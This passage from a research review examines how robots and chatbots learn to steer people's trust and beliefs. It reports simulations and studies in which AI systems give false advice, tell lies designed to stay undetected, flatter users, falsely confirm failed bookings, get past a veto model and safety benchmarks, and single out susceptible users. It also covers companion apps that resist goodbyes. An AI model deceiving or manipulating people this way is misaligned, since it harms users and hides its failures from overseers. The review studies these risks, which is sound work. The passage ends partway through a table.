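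Bringing two plates gains the person 2 − 1 = 1 point, the same as they would gain if the robot brought one more plate instead. The result therefore depends on the person and the robot expecting the same division of work in the second round. Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that real people and robots may not coordinate this way.

### When suspicion is enough

A suspicious person considers that the robot might have brought one plate to influence them. Bringing one plate and leaving the person to bring two earns the robot 3 − θ, while bringing two plates in each round earns it 4 − 8θ. The first is larger whenever θ is above 1/7. A suspicious person who sees the robot bring one plate can therefore infer only that θ is probably above 1/7, which is much weaker evidence that the robot needs help.

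The trick's success still depends on what the person believed beforehand. Losey and Sadigh first assume that the person considers every value of θ from 0 to 1.5 equally likely. After seeing one plate, a trusting person's average estimate of θ is 2/3 and a suspicious person's is 4/7. Both estimates are above 1/3, so both people carry the remaining plates.

They then assume that the person starts out fairly confident that the robot's costs are low. The trusting person's average estimate is now 0.43 and the suspicious person's is 0.22, on opposite sides of the threshold. The robot can still fool the trusting person, but with the suspicious one its best policy is to carry all four plates. Suspicion protects people here only because they also have some idea of what the robot can do, so it would not help a new user who has none.

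### Pushing a table and balancing a pole

Misleading someone does not always harm them. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a person push a table towards a goal, and each wants to get it there with little effort of their own. The simulated person infers how much the robot dislikes effort by comparing its pushes with what they expected. A robot that took this learning into account when planning began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person concluded that the robot had little interest in the goal and took over.

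This lowered the total cost for both of them compared with straightforward pushing. That may be because the simulated people began by estimating the robot's dislike of effort at about 0.1, when the true value averaged 5. Pulling the table backwards gave them a false impression of what the robot was trying to do, but it moved this estimate in the right direction, at least at first. When the simulated people did not learn from the robot's behaviour, the backward pulls were wasted, and the strategy could do worse than straightforward pushing.

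Losey and Sadigh also tested a misleading robot on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. In five trials, the robot always helped. In the other five, it unbalanced the pole at the start so that the person would get more involved. In these trials, people controlled the cart for significantly more of the time, but the pole stayed upright for significantly less time.

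The extra effort is weak evidence that the robot had changed anyone's beliefs, because an unbalanced pole needs more work whatever people think of the robot. The survey answers are better evidence. Agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although keeping it upright was still one of the robot's goals. People's ratings of how well they understood its goal hardly changed (5.45 and 5.05), so they were mistaken but felt nearly as sure. However, the unhelpful robot followed a simple rule inspired by the model, so the study shows that such behaviour can mislead people but does not show that a planner would choose it in this task.

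### False advice for people who do the opposite

The robot and the person had different interests in the plate game. Guo and colleagues showed in their 2021 simulations that a robot can come to mislead a person even when the two share the same score. The robot scouts 15 sites and advises its partner whether to wear protective gear. Combining the penalties for injury and lost time gives these losses:

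| | Wears gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

In the "reverse psychology" model, a person follows the advice with probability equal to their trust and otherwise does the opposite. Suppose the robot is sure there is a threat and trust is 1/3. If it recommends wearing the gear, the person wears it a third of the time and loses 93.7 points on average. If it misleads the person by recommending going without, they wear the gear two-thirds of the time and lose 77.3 points on average, about 16 fewer.

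A piece of false advice also makes the next one more effective. The person finds the threat, counts the advice as a failure and trusts the robot less, which makes them more likely to do the opposite of what it advises next time. Trust of 10% is as useful to this robot as trust of 90%, because it can predict the person's choice equally well in either case. Failures also shift trust further than successes do, so the robot can lower trust faster than it can raise it. It therefore starts giving false advice even when trust is slightly above 50%.

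The manipulation disappears under the disuse model, in which people who don't follow the advice use their own judgement. With trust at 1/3, a third of people follow the advice and the rest do what they would have done anyway. False advice now only sends that third in without gear, so it loses the same 16 points that it saved before. It also reduces trust, which this robot needs.

Low trust is undesirable in the second model only because the robot treats its own estimate of the danger as better than the person's. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the person's information as accurate instead, low trust became preferable because people would then decide for themselves. That seems reasonable, but a planner could still lower trust by making itself look worse than it is.

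Psychologists have observed reverse psychology between people, but Guo and colleagues tested neither model on real users. A designer could still adopt the first model unintentionally. In the armour model, for instance, people with low trust almost always do the opposite of what the robot recommends. The armour controller could not exploit this by lying, because it chose only the display. If it had also chosen the recommendation, the same model would have rewarded false advice.

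### What it costs to reward trust

To discourage this behaviour, Guo and colleagues added a bonus whenever the robot's advice turned out to be correct, since correct advice raises trust. At site *k*, this "trust-seeking" reward is:

reward = task reward + λ(k) if the advice is correct, where λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last, so the robot has an incentive to earn trust early and use it later. With only one site left, the robot still gives false advice to people who distrust it.

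The table shows average team scores over 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot was good at detecting threats and trust began at 1/3. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the robot assumes distrustful people do | What they really do | Task reward only | With trust-seeking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
| The opposite | Use their own judgement | −809 | −763 |
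| Use their own judgement | Use their own judgement | −711 | −713 |
| Use their own judgement | The opposite | −878 | −877 |

In the first row, where the robot's assumption is correct, the bonus lowered the team's score by 65 points, or about 8%. With a less accurate robot, the score fell from −791 to −842. Trust ended at 0.35, barely above where it began, compared with 0.22 without the bonus, so the bonus mostly kept trust from falling. When trust began at 2/3, the score fell only from −798 to −801 with the accurate robot and from −816 to −818 with the less accurate one.

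The second row is a stronger argument for the bonus. If the robot wrongly assumes that people will do the opposite of what it advises, its false advice misleads those who still follow it, and the bonus recovers 46 points by making the advice more honest. A designer who is unsure how distrustful people behave could use the bonus to limit the harm from a wrong model.

The size of the bonus was still a matter of judgement. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to cap its cost. They first choose a function Φ (phi) that gives each level of trust a value, and after each round they pay the robot a bonus of:

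γΦ(new trust) − Φ(old trust)

Here γ (gamma) is the planner's discount factor. Over *N* rounds, the discounted bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(final trust) − Φ(initial trust) because the intermediate terms cancel, so the robot can't collect more by repeatedly lowering and restoring trust. The designer can keep the loss in task score within a chosen limit by making the range of possible final values small enough.

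In the simulation, the robot estimated a 6% chance of danger at the first site, so honest advice was to go without the gear. When the robot was allowed no loss in performance, it reversed this advice once trust fell below a threshold. With an allowed loss of 30 points, it gave honest advice over a wider range of trust, and with 300 points it did so in most cases. The limit on lost performance protects the task score but does not guarantee honest advice.

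### Lies that nobody discovers

A system can learn to mislead people without anyone giving its planner a model of them. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) trained a robot's policy on records of 8,000 simulated games of Cheat, in which players discard cards face down and may lie about them. The robot could see whether the opponent was cheating and advised its human teammate whether to challenge. It gave random advice in these games, so the training data included good and bad advice at every level of trust.

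A policy rewarded only for the team's results learned to give false advice when trust was low. Its teammate then judged the opponent correctly 73% of the time, compared with 53% after random advice. Yu and colleagues tried two rewards that included trust. Accuracy at low trust was 54% with the reward that always counted trust and 42% with the one that counted trust only when it was low.

These rewards also changed which lies the robot told. If the robot denies that a cheating opponent is cheating, a distrustful teammate challenges, and turning over the cards exposes the lie. When the robot falsely accuses an honest opponent, a distrustful teammate does not challenge, so the cards stay face down and the lie goes undetected.

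| Reward | Successful lies that the cards exposed | Successful lies that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Team results only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Results, plus trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Results, plus trust while it is low | 192 | 1,468 |

Yu and colleagues think the last policy balances trust and performance well. It lied less often overall, but it told more than three times as many undetectable lies as the policy that ignored trust. In the simulation, trust changes only when someone turns over the cards, so a reward for trust penalises lies only when they are discovered.

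All the players were simulated, and the programmed teammate tended to do the opposite of the robot's advice when trust was low. The experiment therefore shows that a learning algorithm can find and exploit this tendency, but not that people have it.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Designers can often spot a system's incentive to influence people before training it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents each design as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One node is the system's decision and another is its utility, the score it maximises. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if influencing that thing is a way of changing the score. The paper proves that such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the utility.

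Their example is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. In the equivalent path for the armour task, the display affects trust, trust affects compliance, and compliance affects the seconds lost.

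One remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions does not increase its reward. A trust controller could likewise be scored as if trust stayed where it started. But then earning trust would not raise its score either, and the table-clearing robot would lose its incentive to clear the bottles first.

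A diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, or whether the system would act on it by informing people or by fooling them. The designer must already know the causal relationships to draw one. Even after the designer removes an incentive, the system may still change people's opinions as a side effect.

### Why a short-sighted system is not always safe

If planning ahead creates the problem, one possible solution is to build systems that consider only the present step. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliably this works. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, and revealed if the learning algorithm can find it. A short-sighted learner may behave well only because its algorithm cannot find an incentive that is present.

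In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating subtracted half a point immediately and added a full point in the next round. Under ordinary training, learners that counted only the current round almost never cooperated, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training process that periodically replaced the worst learners with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, even though the reward was the same and each learner still counted only the current round. Learners that had cooperated tended to score well, so the outer process copied them.

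Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same mechanism could favour a system that changes its users. In a simulated news service, adding the outer process made predictions of users' clicks more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity. For a trust controller, the practical risk is that a company keeps whichever version has the best monthly results, which selects for effects over a month even if the software optimises only for the next decision.

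Some misleading behaviour brings an immediate reward, so a system can choose it without planning ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users doubt later recommendations, so a planner that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further avoids it. Similarly, the robot in the gear simulation gives false advice at the last site, where it has no later rounds to plan for. A system has to look ahead to build up someone's trust or distrust for later use, but it can exploit existing distrust without planning ahead.

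### When influence changes the score itself

The armour controller can change people's trust but not how many seconds a search takes. Other systems are scored on users' clicks or ratings, and they can influence how users judge them. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences.

In their main example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third. By that measure, converting him is the best policy, although Bob would have rejected it at the start.

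Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a simplified case in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can sustain a higher average score after changing the person than it could without doing so, a planner that looks far enough ahead will always make the change. The theorem does not apply directly to most trust controllers, because people can regain or lose trust. Still, a controller scored on users' reported trust or satisfaction could likewise score higher by changing its users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm found such a policy, recommending media that changed simulated users' preferences.

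Scoring the system by Bob's original preferences would avoid his conversion, but the system would keep serving those preferences even if he later changed his mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. Their definition of influence also assumes a "do nothing" option as a baseline. A decision aid has no obvious one, because it has to display something and even the plainest display affects trust.

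### Hiding information from someone with the same goals

Giving the system exactly the person's goals would remove the conflict in the plate game, but it would not remove every reason to keep people in the dark. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study an assistant that shares the person's reward function. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it gives them less information when another action would have told them more and had the same effect on everything else. Whether this pays depends on how the person makes decisions:

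- **The person decides perfectly.** The assistant may still hide something as a signal, if it knows something important that it can't communicate directly. However, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an equally good arrangement in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere.
- **The person considers only immediate results.** The assistant may hide facts to see what the person chooses without them, and so learn their preferences. This reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want.
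- **The person makes more mistakes when given more information.** The assistant may remove details to make the choice easier.

The last case resembles the armour controller leaving out the thermal images because they slow people down. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because people who know the assistant's policy can allow for what it leaves out and still form accurate beliefs. Few operators, however, know their software's policy. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a robot sometimes dropped bottles on purpose to make people more cautious. The researchers assumed that people would not expect deliberate deception. An operator who discovered this might stop treating a dropped bottle as evidence of clumsiness, which would make the robot's model of trust wrong.

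Designers can look for manipulation before anyone uses the system. Because the best policy depends so much on the assumed model of the person, they can compute it under several models and list the situations in which the system's advice contradicts its own estimate of the facts. This check would reveal the false advice in the gear simulation, where the recommendation reverses as trust falls while the estimated danger stays the same. It would miss the robot with the plates, which gives no advice. To detect manipulation there, designers would have to compare what the robot does with what it would do if the person already knew how much it could carry.

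## Have systems trained on people's reactions learned to manipulate them?

Designers can search a planning robot's policy for manipulation because they wrote its model of the person, but a chatbot trained on approval has no such model to inspect. During training, the chatbot writes responses, users or a stand-in for them score each one, and the software makes high-scoring responses more likely. If insecure users reward reassurance and confident users reward facts, the chatbot will learn to reassure users who seem insecure from the conversation. It then treats people differently, as a trust-adaptive controller does, although nobody has built an estimator or decided what it should estimate.

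Three claims about systems trained on people's reactions need separate evidence. Simulations give good support to the claim that these systems can learn to single out susceptible people. The evidence that companies' products have done so is much weaker. The longest experiment doesn't support the third claim, that covert steering has large effects on people, because it found a small effect.

### Learning whom to mislead

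Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Other language models played all the users and decided whether to give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the responses that earned the most approval and away from those that earned the least.

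They tried four settings, and each offered a harmful way to win approval:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users in a therapy-style chat want an excuse for drug use, theft or violence | Encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Users want to book a trip, but the booking tool fails where they can't see it | Tell them that the booking succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
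| Users wonder whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Users ask about politics | Agree with their views, however extreme |

Meta had already trained the chatbot to be safe, so in most of these settings it almost never behaved harmfully at first. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training.

All the users in these first tests rewarded the harmful response, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a mix of susceptible users, who still rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave the rest sound advice. The same trained model gave opposite advice to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for their character traits.

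The chatbot received background notes on each user. The notes on susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which gave it much of the information an estimator would otherwise have to infer. Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the notes didn't imply this. Even then, the two groups must have differed in some way that the chatbot could learn from.

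The chatbot did not have to plan far ahead to behave this way. Training covered only one or two exchanges at a time, and approval followed almost immediately. Attempts to train over as many as ten exchanges did not produce more harm, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this made little difference in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up to three-quarters of the data. They also had a second language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the second model had let through.

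In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to make users doubt whether they wanted to travel, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Users would discover a false confirmation at the airport, but they might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged them to avoid admitting an error. Similarly, when penalised for exposed lies, Yu and colleagues' card-playing robot told more lies that stayed hidden.

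Standard safety tests did not reveal the problem either. The chatbot that misled 2% of users scored the same as the original model on published tests of flattery and toxic language. This is expected, since these tests don't reproduce the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safe examples improved the therapy chatbot's scores but did not remove the behaviour, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

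Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not much more help. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### Does the result hold for other models?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models on them. The models had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. Half the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

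Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when advising on a risky first step (0.81) and when discussing politics (0.72). The researchers traced the reversal between therapy and advice to two differences in the settings. The therapy instructions gave the chatbot the role of a therapist and explicitly described the user as vulnerable, while the only sign of susceptibility in the advice setting was a tone that sought validation. When the researchers added the therapist's role and the explicit description to the advice setting and removed the differences in tone, larger models were safer than smaller ones there too.

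The advice setting is closer to ordinary use, where chatbots aren't normally given a note about how gullible a user is. In this setting, the models inferred susceptibility from writing style, which partly addresses the doubt about the background notes. However, the researchers had used a language model to rewrite some messages so that the styles differed more.

Safety training protected users better in these experiments than in the earlier ones. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter chatbots without safety training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained chatbots of the same size exploited them little or not at all. The training method probably matters. Williams and colleagues trained models on the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could have a large influence if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues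 compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write.

Their scoring also let the models succeed without doing harm. For instance, asking users a question raised the score in both the therapy and advice settings. But the scores came from a language model whose estimates of user satisfaction often differed from a second model's. Simulations like these show what behavior training can produce when users react in a particular way, but not how many real users react that way.

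### Training on real approval

Companies have trained chatbots on real reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reactions that people can add to messages from Meta's assistant. They trained a model to predict which messages would get a "Love" reaction, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

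The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. Hearts are rare, so this amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The heart-weighted version's tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye unnecessarily, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every message.

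This confirms that training on real approval can produce behaviour that wins approval without serving the user. But the trick was crude and applied to everybody, and Han and colleagues do not report that the chatbot treated susceptible people differently. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotional dependence would be the greater worry. However, more hearts there could equally mean that people liked a warmer tone.

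In a more serious case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

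The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The case is consistent with the simulations but doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery.

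Before the update was released, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company released it based on their reaction. A trial that counts thumbs up is a poor check on a model trained to earn them, because the same weakness in users' judgement affects both the training and the trial.

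The update's flattery was widespread, which is probably why OpenAI saw the problem within days. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, the averages would hardly have changed. OpenAI does not describe the update as singling out vulnerable people.

Other developers use engagement as the target. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of work to make a chatbot more engaging on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *SAGE* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrites the instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot. It tests the new versions on live users and judges them mainly by how many people return the next day. Its developers chose this measure over clinical ones because the system logs it automatically, and they cite evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more. But the measure doesn't distinguish good support from dependence, which might also bring people back.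 Krueger and colleagues used a simulated news service to show how repeatedly keeping the best performer can select for effects on users that nobody intended.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, provide the clearest evidence of manipulative behaviour in products on sale. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

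The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and was the only one that sold no premium extras.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, at which point they were free to leave. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

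| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
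| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send extra messages in reply to the other tactics. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. The hint worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

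The needy and coercive replies made people want to stop using the app, so companies have a reason to avoid those replies. People stayed longest after the hint, and it caused no measurable backlash. A company that kept whichever reply lengthened sessions without losing customers would therefore end up using the hint.

These findings don't show that the apps learned this behavior from training on engagement. Their designers may have written clinging characters on purpose, or the underlying models may have picked up the style from fiction. The findings also don't show targeting, since every conversation was new to the app and gave it only four messages to work from. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the business model creates an incentive for this behavior. The contrast with Flourish fits that argument, but a single exception is weak evidence.

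*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. Training a chatbot to prolong conversations might therefore favour romantic messages. But people already attached to a chatbot are probably more likely both to write such messages and to stay longer, so the messages may not be the cause of the longer conversations.

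### How far AI can move opinions

Learning to influence people matters more if the influence is strong, and it is strong when an AI argues openly for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in text conversations about British policy issues. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, professional fundraisers raised donations to a charity by 6.6 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

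The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later.

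In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make that distinction harder to draw. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than most people could inspect in a quarter of an hour. People were largely unable to tell the true claims from the false ones, and the two were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

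These people had agreed to discuss a political question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people who had already used it for four weeks joined the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's version had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary version, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

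| | Covert, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The covert effect on the first measure could easily be zero. The three-question scale is more sensitive and did detect a small shift.

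One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned, and the researchers had to add news stories and suggested topics to raise that to 60%. Another is that the covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, against 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who heard the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's.

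An earlier experiment on the same platform helps separate the two. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present the subject either favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can therefore have a moderate effect when people are discussing the subject it is slanted on.

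In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared outside them. The eight-week result supports this argument for political opinion, where chances to persuade are rare. It has less bearing on chatbots trained on people's reactions, because the chatbot in that study followed a fixed, deliberately restrained instruction and did not learn from experience which arguments worked on whom.

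### When the target is trust

Changing someone's opinion about basic income is also different from changing their trust in the chatbot. A decision aid has many more chances to influence trust, because its reliability is at issue whenever it gives advice. The armour robot shows people something at every building, so a slanted display would reach them every time. But people who soon find out whether the advice was right would also have more chances to notice the slant. The small political effect is therefore a poor guide to whether the effect on trust would be larger or smaller.

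Some experiments have measured trust while studying something else. Velez and colleagues found no detectable change in how much the covert group trusted the platform (0.026 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.087). Yet this group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to go on using it. A system that monitored only reported trust would have missed this damage. People who trusted the platform beforehand seemed easier to persuade (an effect of 0.060, against 0.021 for the others), but that difference could be due to chance.

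Srinivasan and Thomason's false "thinking" message was closer to a direct test, and it brought no real improvement. But it was only one weak tactic, and a system that could try many and keep the ones that worked might do better.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models, which could lie, raised belief when they argued for the theory and lowered it when they argued against it. People whose model had promoted the theory reported more trust in AI afterwards than people whose model had debunked it. Promotion may have raised trust, or debunking may have lowered it because people tend to dislike being corrected. Either way, training on those trust ratings would have favoured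 the model that promoted the conspiracy.

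## Is it wrong to steer an operator's trust if decisions improve?

Steering can lead someone to a better decision and still give them a reason to object. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a person who plans an evening of drinking against their own better judgement. Their friends want to prevent it, so they share articles about how fattening alcohol is without revealing their motive. The person reads the articles and stays sober. The person would agree that this was a good decision, but Susser and colleagues still call the friends' influence manipulation because it was hidden.

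Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence over another person's decision-making. People who are persuaded or coerced know what is happening to them, because persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes every acceptable option but one. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in judgement, and do so more effectively when they know a particular person's weaknesses, but only the hiddenness is essential to the definition. Manipulators don't have to lie, since true information can also mislead. Manipulation damages autonomy, the ability to make choices for reasons that one recognises as one's own. Susser and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be right, for instance to save a kidnapping victim, but they argue that it still does this harm, which people must weigh against the benefit. A hidden attempt to steer an operator's trust would therefore still be manipulation,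 even if better decisions could excuse it.

Some philosophers count blatant guilt trips as manipulation too. Susser and colleagues reply that people who recognise a guilt trip can take it into account and still make their own decision. By that reasoning, a companion app that openly pleads with departing users pressures them but does not manipulate them, which many people would find too lenient. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

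Definitions also differ on what has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective the user doesn't know about. If operators knew that the armour controller aimed to save time, secretly steering their trust for that purpose would not meet this definition, but it would still meet the one by Susser and colleagues.

### Four marks of manipulation by software

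*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that learn to influence people without their designers intending it. It discusses four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people would raise its score in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which it could do without having a mind. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is hard to define because deciding which changes in someone's beliefs are harmful involves value judgements.

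An incentive alone does not make a system manipulative, because the system may never act on it. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include software that orders maths exercises to help students learn. Carroll and colleagues point out that such software would be useless if it did not change what students believe.

Intent is usually hard to establish because a trained network has no readable list of its goals and expectations, but trust controllers are an exception. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, according to its own model and score. The armour controller meets this definition because it is built to pick the display with the highest value, calculated from a model and score that its designers wrote down. Its designers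 therefore could not call its effects on trust accidental, though this does not prove that it manipulates anyone.

### Trust that depends on performance

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change the trust. If people trust a program because it has a polished interface, their trust is unwarranted, even if the program is excellent. The paper also argues that people trust a system to do something in particular, which it calls a contract, and that researchers should state the contract. An operator might trust a robot to detect gunmen but not to report everything it detects.

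They propose measuring trust, changing how trustworthy the system actually is (for instance by impairing it), and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted.

A controller that rewards high trust could fail this test by doing what it was designed to do. Suppose researchers secretly make the robot less accurate. Operators begin to doubt it, and the controller leaves out evidence until their trust recovers, because it treats even justified doubt as a disturbance to correct. A controller that tries to match trust to trustworthiness should pass, but only if it detects the drop in accuracy. Researchers should therefore impair the robot without giving the controller that information.

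### Five cases compared

The table applies these ideas to five cases from the experiments and simulations.

| Case | Incentive and intent | What is hidden | Effect on the person | Does trust depend on trustworthiness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
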